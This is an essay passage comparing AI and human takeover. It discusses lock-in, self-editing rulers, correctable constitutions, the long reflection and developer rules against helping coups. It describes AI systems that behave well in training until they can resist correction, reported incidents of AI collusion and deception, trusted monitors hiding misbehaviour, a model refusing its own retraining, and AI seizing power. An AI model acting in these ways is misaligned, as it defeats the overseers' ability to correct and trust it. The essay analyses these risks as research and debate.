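A more basic objection is that good behaviour in training may reveal little about a very capable system. Suppose one AI wants people to flourish and another wants only to make paperclips. If both understand that developers will alter a system that misbehaves, both will behave perfectly until they are powerful enough to resist being altered. Developers would reward them equally and couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour in training. This doesn't show that the kind AI is unlikely.

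Training may also produce goals that nobody intended. Commenters on LessWrong mentioned a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Davidson doubts that AI systems will care about anything truly alien, because he thinks humans and AI divide the world into much the same concepts. But measuring rulers are a familiar concept too, so an AI could share our concepts and still have a worthless goal.

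Davidson expected developers to train AI more on automatically scored tasks, such as writing software, and this worried him. Such tasks reward a system for making progress, using resources well and solving hard problems, and might even make it dislike seeing the clock show that it is behind schedule. A ruler with these drives might run the world efficiently but produce little that anyone values, though Davidson still expected it to create a good deal of value. He suggested training a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking how it treated them.

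By 2026, AI systems had already colluded and deceived humans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel devoted a segment of his interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, to recent incidents. These incidents are direct evidence that AI systems are not reliably honest. They are weaker evidence about what an AI would do with power over the world, since a system might deceive its supervisors to finish a task without having any cruel aims. In Davidson's terms, they suggest that developers are struggling to make AI systems corrigible, which makes an AI takeover more likely but only moderately increases the chance that the AI's values would be bad.

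Collusion between AI systems is another problem for his argument. He accepts that people may be unable to supervise AI systems much cleverer than they are, but hopes developers could build up to supervising such systems gradually, presumably by using systems they already trust to check slightly more capable ones. That would fail if the trusted systems hid the misbehaviour of the systems they were checking.

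Whether the premise is true may also depend on how hard it is to give AI systems good values. If it is easy, an AI that takes over may well be kind. If it is very hard, there was little reason to expect good values even before a takeover, and the starting average of 1 was wrong. On this view, people who disagree about Davidson's conclusion mostly disagree about how hard alignment is.

### What a human ruler might keep

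The opposing case starts from the familiar fact that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this is true even of people who do terrible things. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a concept Yudkowsky proposed. Putin's CEV is what he would want if he were wiser, knew far more and no longer had to fight to keep power.

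According to the post, Putin has friends, almost certainly loves some people, and shares most people's sense of beauty. Someone like that would probably want a world full of flourishing beings who enjoyed themselves in human ways, even if they were all his children or copies of himself. The post predicts that most animals and most current AI systems would end up with very different aims if they reflected without supervision, perhaps leaving the universe nearly empty, so its argument doesn't assume that all minds become good when they become wise.

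According to the post, some rulers might torture their enemies forever, but a ruler could do this to thousands of people on Earth while trillions flourished elsewhere. The bad would then outweigh the good only if he created vast numbers of new victims. This argument compares total good with total bad, so it depends on the ruler wanting those trillions to exist. A commenter suggested that a selfish ruler might instead store most of the galaxy's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court. If he terrorised the court, there would be little flourishing elsewhere to outweigh their suffering. The reply was that most people want children, who would want children of their own, and that this alone would fill the cosmos in time.

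Commenters also disagreed about whether cruel people would remain cruel after reflection, and one thought Putin controlling AGI would be worse than human extinction. The post's author was at least 90% confident in the more hopeful view in Putin's case. Both views are guesses, since nobody has gone through this kind of reflection.

A simpler argument for human rulers is that they would be less likely to kill everybody. Most of what people want, beyond food and safety, involves other people. Even a tyrant needs other people alive if he wants to be loved or feared. One LessWrong commenter argued that a terrible society, unlike an extinct one, might still change for the better.

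Another commenter replied that a dictator might prefer AI companions because they could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. The president's digital citizens are already a step in this direction, and she doesn't need human citizens for work or applause. There is also less hope of later change if her regime can no longer be corrected. But that doesn't favour an AI ruler, because an AI that seized power has already refused to let people correct it.

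### What a successor would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander, who invented the story of Gandhi and the pills, asked what AI systems that eventually replaced humans would need to have in common with us for the future to be worth having. He began with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

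Alexander could imagine agreeing with either man. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art that we might not understand. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips and erases all records of human history to use their atoms.

Consciousness matters most to Alexander. If it disappeared from the universe, he thinks everything of value might be lost, and nobody knows whether an AI clever enough to replace us would be conscious. He would also accept successors who were clearly separate individuals more willingly than a single hive mind, and he hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make them, but it might have no music, which Alexander suspects is a side effect of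 how human brains developed.

A reader objected that art and individuality shouldn't matter if the successors are happy, and compared dismissing their joy because its source is unfamiliar to looking down on people who enjoy genre novels. Others replied that this view would approve of "wireheading", or stimulating a mind directly so that it feels constant pleasure while doing nothing. One compared joy to a finger pointing at things like learning, play and friendship, and said that filling the universe with joy alone would be like filling it with pointing fingers. Facts about AI can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what is valuable.

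The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a stricter test, arguing that we should give the future moral worth only if we can recognise it as human, because our ethical ideas stop applying to very different beings. It asks, for instance, what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. That is a good reason to doubt our judgements about such minds, but a weaker reason to deny that they matter, since a being can suffer even if we find its life hard to understand.

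Alexander would be uneasy even about successors with all the right traits. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may be conscious, cultured and more advanced than we are, but he thinks humans would still be right to resist, because humans have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

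### Whether an edited ruler would pass

The president fails this last test at sixty, before she edits anything, because she took power by force. An AI that seized the country would also fail it, since taking power by force is wrong whether a human or a machine does it.

At sixty she does well on the other tests, since she is certainly conscious and an individual, and she loves her husband and her novels. Three hundred years later, the answers are much less clear. If emulations aren't conscious, she fails the most important test completely. Her thousand copies might count as a thousand individuals, or as something closer to a hive mind if she keeps them nearly identical. She may still do science because it is useful, but she might have edited out her love of novels to save time.

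She might also merge with her AI systems. Alexander expects this to be rare, partly because it would require rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it would be unclear how it was still the same brain. The human part also might not help. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. A ruler who merged with AI to become more capable might face similar pressure to let the machine make every decision.

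Human and AI takeovers are not completely separate. A LessWrong commenter noted that any human who took over the world would observe, decide and act largely through AI, and that humans would have designed and trained any AI that did so. The commenter wondered whether the "transhuman form" of someone like Musk would have good, bad or just alien aims.

Self-modification weakens the case for human rulers because it can make their values less predictable. In the invented example, the humans' values varied less than the AI's, because everyone knows roughly what people are like. If the president's edits gradually widened her spread from 1 to 3, she would become as unpredictable as the AI without gaining its better starting average. She could avoid this by protecting her love for other people from every edit. Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* also suggested trying each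 change for a while, then letting the earlier self decide whether to keep it. They noted that a short trial would catch an obvious mistake, but only a very long one would reveal drift that built up over thousands of small edits.

Who rules the future is also a separate question from who lives in it. An AI ruler could preserve billions of people who fall in love, play games and write songs, while a human ruler could replace them with unconscious machines that praised her. Her subjects would have some reason to prefer her to an AI as long as her human attachments made her want people like them to exist. If she edited those attachments away, a kind AI would be the better choice, provided her subjects could know that its kindness was real.

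## Whether a new regime could be kept open to correction

Suppose in the first week after the takeover, the president is still torn about keeping power and asks her lawyers for a constitution that later generations could correct. If the lawyers let a simple majority change anything in it, one frightened majority could give a single person all the power, and that person could abolish voting. So to keep the rest of the constitution open to correction, the lawyers have to make at least one rule very hard to change.

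In *The Precipice*, Ord's guiding principle was to minimise lock-in, but he noted that some options are worth closing because taking them would close many others. In an endnote reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he considered locking in only the minimisation of lock-in itself. But he thought it might be better to delay dangerous choices or require a large supermajority for them, in case people later found a good reason to make one. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later.

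### Institutions with chosen openings

The three authors suggest an institution that could be changed only by a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the president's country, AI officials would obey the constitution instead of her. They would refuse any order that contradicted it and accept an amendment only if it came by the prescribed route. Voters could therefore still change the law, but the president couldn't change it by decree and a general couldn't change it by force.

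A ruler can keep such an opening and still control the outcome, as the president would by giving the vote to her loyal digital citizens. So the constitution would also need rules on who may create new voters, and each extra rule might block something good. A ban on designing voters would prevent this, but it might also stop a later society from giving the vote to artificial minds that deserved it.

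A delay can protect a rule without making it permanent. Suppose each decade has an independent 5% chance of a panic in which most voters want to give one person sole power. If a single vote is enough to grant that power, the chance that someone gains it within two hundred years is about 64%. If the change needs majorities in two successive decades, the chance falls to about 4%. However, a leader could spend the ten years between votes manufacturing the second majority, and good amendments to the same rule would also have to wait.

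Voters may also fail to use a chance to change the rules. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay in the "Better Futures" series, MacAskill notes that researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than simple plurality, yet hardly any major institution has adopted them. He thinks this is because a new method changes who has power. The procedure the lawyers pick in the first week might therefore last for centuries, even though the constitution allows people to replace it.

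It is harder to write moral argument into a constitution than voting, because somebody has to judge the arguments. MacAskill, writing about the values developers give to AI, argues that a slightly mistaken way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, whereas a slightly mistaken moral view is more likely to preserve itself. If the same holds for a constitution, AI judges with a duty to hear objections could recover from more of the founders' mistakes than judges given a list of moral answers.

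Keeping a regime open to correction takes much the same technology as locking it in. Engineers who can build AI officials that accept only lawful amendments can also build ones that reject every amendment, so whoever supervises the engineers in the first year matters at least as much as the text of the constitution.

### The long reflection

Ord proposed keeping options open through a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying its own future to a very low level, then work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. He guessed this might take centuries or more. In interviews that MichaelA also collects, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and once suggested a million years. He wanted people to commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as understanding the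 world better. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. Instead, the systems could offer arguments for people to judge.

The proposal would block hasty decisions with permanent effects. If the president's officials wanted to hand out star systems in her third year, they would have to wait.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called the long reflection "spectacularly bad". Ord replied in 2026, in the comments on an essay by Wei Dai, that critics like Hanson attack a version that would ban all new technology, while he would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He also doesn't want a formal body to run the process, since nobody ran the moral progress of the past three thousand years. Delaying only radical steps answers part of the worry in *The Long Reflection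 as the Great Stagnation* that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, because most technology would still advance. But people couldn't learn from trying the radical steps.

Ord also said that he had always pictured the reflection taking place before superintelligence. That makes it a plan for avoiding the president's position. Once somebody has AI that can take over the world, one of the choices the reflection was meant to delay has already been made.

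Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period without first making the decisions people are supposed to examine during it. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power with all the weapons. People might also have to enhance their minds, and they might be unable to undo either change.

Stocker thinks the reflection would be unstable too, because whoever broke it first might gain a galaxy. The more likely it seems that somebody will break it, the less anyone gains by waiting. If a hundred groups each had a 0.1% chance of breaking it in any year, the chance that it would last a century would be about 1 in 22,000. With only one such group, the chance would be about 90%, but that group would be very close to a dominant institution. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could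 maintain the reflection.

When a reader raised a similar worry, MichaelA replied that nobody has a detailed answer, but that a civilisation that reached a long reflection would probably have found one, because it would have needed one to survive. That is reasonable for a civilisation that survived by cooperating, but one that survived because a single ruler disarmed everybody else would have found an answer that closes off its future. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the more moderate conclusion that safety and open options have to be traded against each other at every stage, so it makes little sense to finish with one before starting on the other.

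Stocker also doubts that there is one best society to discover. A city couldn't have had both the broad political participation of Athens and the discipline of Sparta in full. The thinkers wouldn't be neutral either. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that relied on it, and philosophers living off the labour of artificial minds might find reasons why those minds didn't matter. But a reflection that ended in a compromise between several good societies would still be useful if it ruled out the terrible ones.

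In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) thinks extra time wouldn't be enough, because people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and strongly driven by status, and mostly don't realise how serious these flaws are. He wants a long process of fixing them, during which nobody gets the power to derail it permanently. He doubts that humanity could be secure until most of that work is done, since flawed people might end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing and expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. That may be true of a whole culture, but a ruler could edit her own mind within hours, which may leave no time to notice a trap.

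Lukas Gloor, whose article MichaelA quotes, pointed out in effect that preserving options is least helpful in the cases where people most need help. If careful, modest altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. The danger comes from cases in which compassionate people never get control. Subjects have more reason to fear a president who wouldn't sincerely hold a long reflection than one who would. An insincere president might still announce a reflection, appoint herself its guardian, and declare after each century that people weren't ready to decide.

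### Measures that have to come before a takeover

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve itself very quickly. In a later essay, MacAskill explains why leaders might accept one. He thinks it is much better to have 80% of a very large pie than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same share on average, so only leaders who would have little use for the last fifth have reason to prefer the first. After the takeover, the president has the whole pie and no longer faces the 20% risk, so this reason to share no longer applies.

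MacAskill warns that his proposals are preliminary and that many may prove mistaken or even harmful. Several would divide power. Governments could buy military AI from more than one company and have more than one branch oversee it. Allies of the United States could gain bargaining power by building data centres and expanding their part in making advanced chips. Several democracies could develop superintelligence together, because he thinks the board of whichever project builds it could turn into something like a world government. His reasoning is that the board would decide whom the AI obeys, and AI labour might soon make up over 99% of the economy.

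Dividing power prevents a seizure only if the other holders can stop any one of them who attempts it. Suppose an army buys AI from three companies, and each company's systems have an independent 10% chance of secretly serving a plotter. If a coup needs all three, the chance that all are disloyal is 0.1%. If any one could carry it out alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. The three could also share a weakness, such as the same stolen training method. And the president could defeat the arrangement by ordering all three companies to hand over their systems, unless courts and soldiers who didn't depend on those systems refused to help her.

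Dividing power between countries has different drawbacks. MacAskill admits that some of these measures could contribute to an arms race. Countries that share power might also respond too slowly to a real emergency, and a leader could cite such an emergency as her reason for ending the arrangement.

Expiry dates are a less demanding option. MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the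 temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date stops a hurried decision from lasting just because nobody gets round to changing it. But renewal has to be a real choice, as it could be for Intelsat's members, which were separate governments. The president's digital citizens would renew her powers every time. Jefferson justified the rule by saying that the earth belongs to the living generation, but if nobody ages, the founders will still be alive at every renewal. An expiry date can also remove protections. If the ban on sole power had to be renewed every 20 years, a would-be ruler would only have to block renewal once.

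It's also unclear how to measure the period. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years. If AI officials think a hundred times as fast as people, they do 2,000 years of thinking in 20 calendar years, and they could come to treat an emergency decree as ancient custom before anyone reviewed it. But a law that expired after 20 years of their thinking would come up for renewal about every ten weeks, which is too often for a human parliament.

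Some limits are easiest to agree on before anyone cares about them. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. Other restrictions could start automatically, for instance when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Few governments would object today, because they don't expect to send anything that far. The clause would give later critics a legal argument against the first country to seize a star system, but it wouldn't prevent the seizure.

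### Rules that AI developers set for their models

MacAskill also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Some developers have published similar rules. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic told them never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic itself asks. OpenAI made a less specific commitment in the late-2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It said it wouldn't allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

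If the rules work, they restore some of the protection that human staff once provided. When the president ordered the project to train its systems to obey only her, she would have had to rely on human engineers if the model had refused to help write the training code, and some of them might have revealed the order.

A company can enforce such a rule against its customers, but the rule is much harder to enforce against the company itself. The people who write the rule also train the models, and they could rewrite it or train another model without it. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models but not some models the company trains for specialised purposes. Neither document gives an outsider the power to stop the company from building a model that would help its own executives. A model might refuse to help with its own retraining, but it can't stop engineers from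 doing it.

MacAskill proposes backing the rules with thorough testing and with security that limits what even senior executives can do with the systems. Outside inspectors would have to see the models a company uses internally as well as those it sells, because a plotter would probably keep the loyal model for internal use. They would also need a way to stop the company if they found a problem. Inspection would work better against executives than against someone like the president, because a head of government who wanted the loyal model for herself could dismiss the inspectors.

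An AI system's refusal to help with illegitimate seizures of power could also obstruct people who want to remove a tyrant. Rebels planning to capture the president's palace would look to most AI systems like people planning a coup. The rule depends on what counts as legitimate, and after three centuries the ruler's lawyers would have had time to define that in her favor.

### Measures that depend on the ruler's consent

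Once the president controls the army and the AI systems, nobody else can limit her power, but she might choose to limit it herself. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would prefer to leave room for moral growth. That may be true of most people, and the president might agree in her first week, but the argument is less persuasive to someone who feels sure that her constitution is just.

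A ruler would need to consent only once to an act that took away her power to withdraw consent. She could order her AI systems to obey the constitution instead of her, then have independent engineers check that no hidden loyalty remained. If she only promised to respect the constitution, the limits on her power would depend on her continued consent. The best time to give the irreversible order is early, before she can keep power indefinitely and has grown used to ruling.

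The constitution could also limit how a ruler edits her own mind. A one-year waiting period would stop edits she wanted only during a bad week. It wouldn't stop her from changing a great deal over time, because she could apply for the next small edit as soon as the last one was finished.

A limit on the total change would do better. Suppose each yearly edit keeps 98% of her traits, as in the earlier example. A rule that no single edit may change more than 2% would allow all three hundred edits, while a rule that she must keep at least 80% of the traits she had on taking office would stop her after eleven. But the second rule would treat losing her spite the same as losing her compassion, and a ruler who began badly could not change more than 20% of her traits, even to improve.

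The simplest rule would bar rulers from editing their own minds while in office. A ruler could make any edits she liked after stepping down, but she would have to win an election to return, so voters could judge the person she had become. She might therefore avoid an edit that would have made her kinder, because she didn't want to risk an election. She could also have edits done in secret, so enforcing the rule would require doctors or inspectors who didn't answer to her.

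### A veto for an earlier self

Instead of limiting the edits, the constitution could give a veto over the ruler's decisions to someone who hasn't changed. This could be, for example, a copy of the ruler from the day she took office, much like the stored judge.

Suppose the president, at sixty, approved a special punishment for saboteurs in which engineers copy the convict's mind and run it alone in an empty room for what feels like a thousand years. At two hundred, after reading transcripts from those rooms and arguing about them for a decade, she wants to abolish the punishment. The law requires the consent of an earlier copy of her own mind, so officials wake the copy and explain the proposal. As far as the copy can remember, the takeover was last month and saboteurs have just killed two of her friends. She decides that her later self has become too lenient or that the enemy has manipulated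 her, and she refuses.

The copy would refuse for the same reason if the ruler wanted to starve a rebellious province. She compares each proposal with what she valued at sixty and can't reliably tell whether a change in values came from reflection or drift, so she blocks changes for the better as readily as changes for the worse.

Whole societies would have the same problem. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader suggested using the values of people in 2026 as a fixed check on later values. The reader reasoned that if almost everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would hate, a destructive ideology had probably taken over. But the reader added that earlier civilisations with the same idea would probably have locked in the belief that wives should obey their husbands.

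A panel of unmodified citizens might do better than the copy. If the law chose 500 of them by lot, many would vote to end the punishment because they or their children could suffer it. Their advantage would come from that risk and have little to do with being unmodified. If the ruler instead wanted to stop people from deleting digital workers at will, the same 500 might refuse because they would lose cheap labour. She could also get round the panel by waiting until nearly everybody had accepted some improvement to their memory and nobody qualified to serve.

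Even a veto that blocks good and bad changes equally often might be worth having if bad changes are harder to reverse. Suppose a ruler proposes 20 corrupt changes and 20 corrections over a thousand years, and the veto blocks 18 of each. If she can propose the corrections again later, but one of the blocked corruptions would have let her abolish the veto and everything else, the veto may do more good than harm. This is an argument for a veto that only delays changes, say for ten years. But if the regime convicts five saboteurs a year, fifty more people would be sent to the empty rooms while the president waited.

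The lawyers could also make the veto apply in only one direction. The president could abolish a punishment or give up a power at once, but she would need the copy's consent, and perhaps the panel's, to add one. Under this arrangement she could close the rooms the same day. Some changes would be hard to classify, since abolishing the penalty for police who torture prisoners also abolishes a punishment. And a ruler free to give up any power could disband the guards who stop the next person from seizing it, so the lawyers would have to make an exception for the rule they originally set out to protect.
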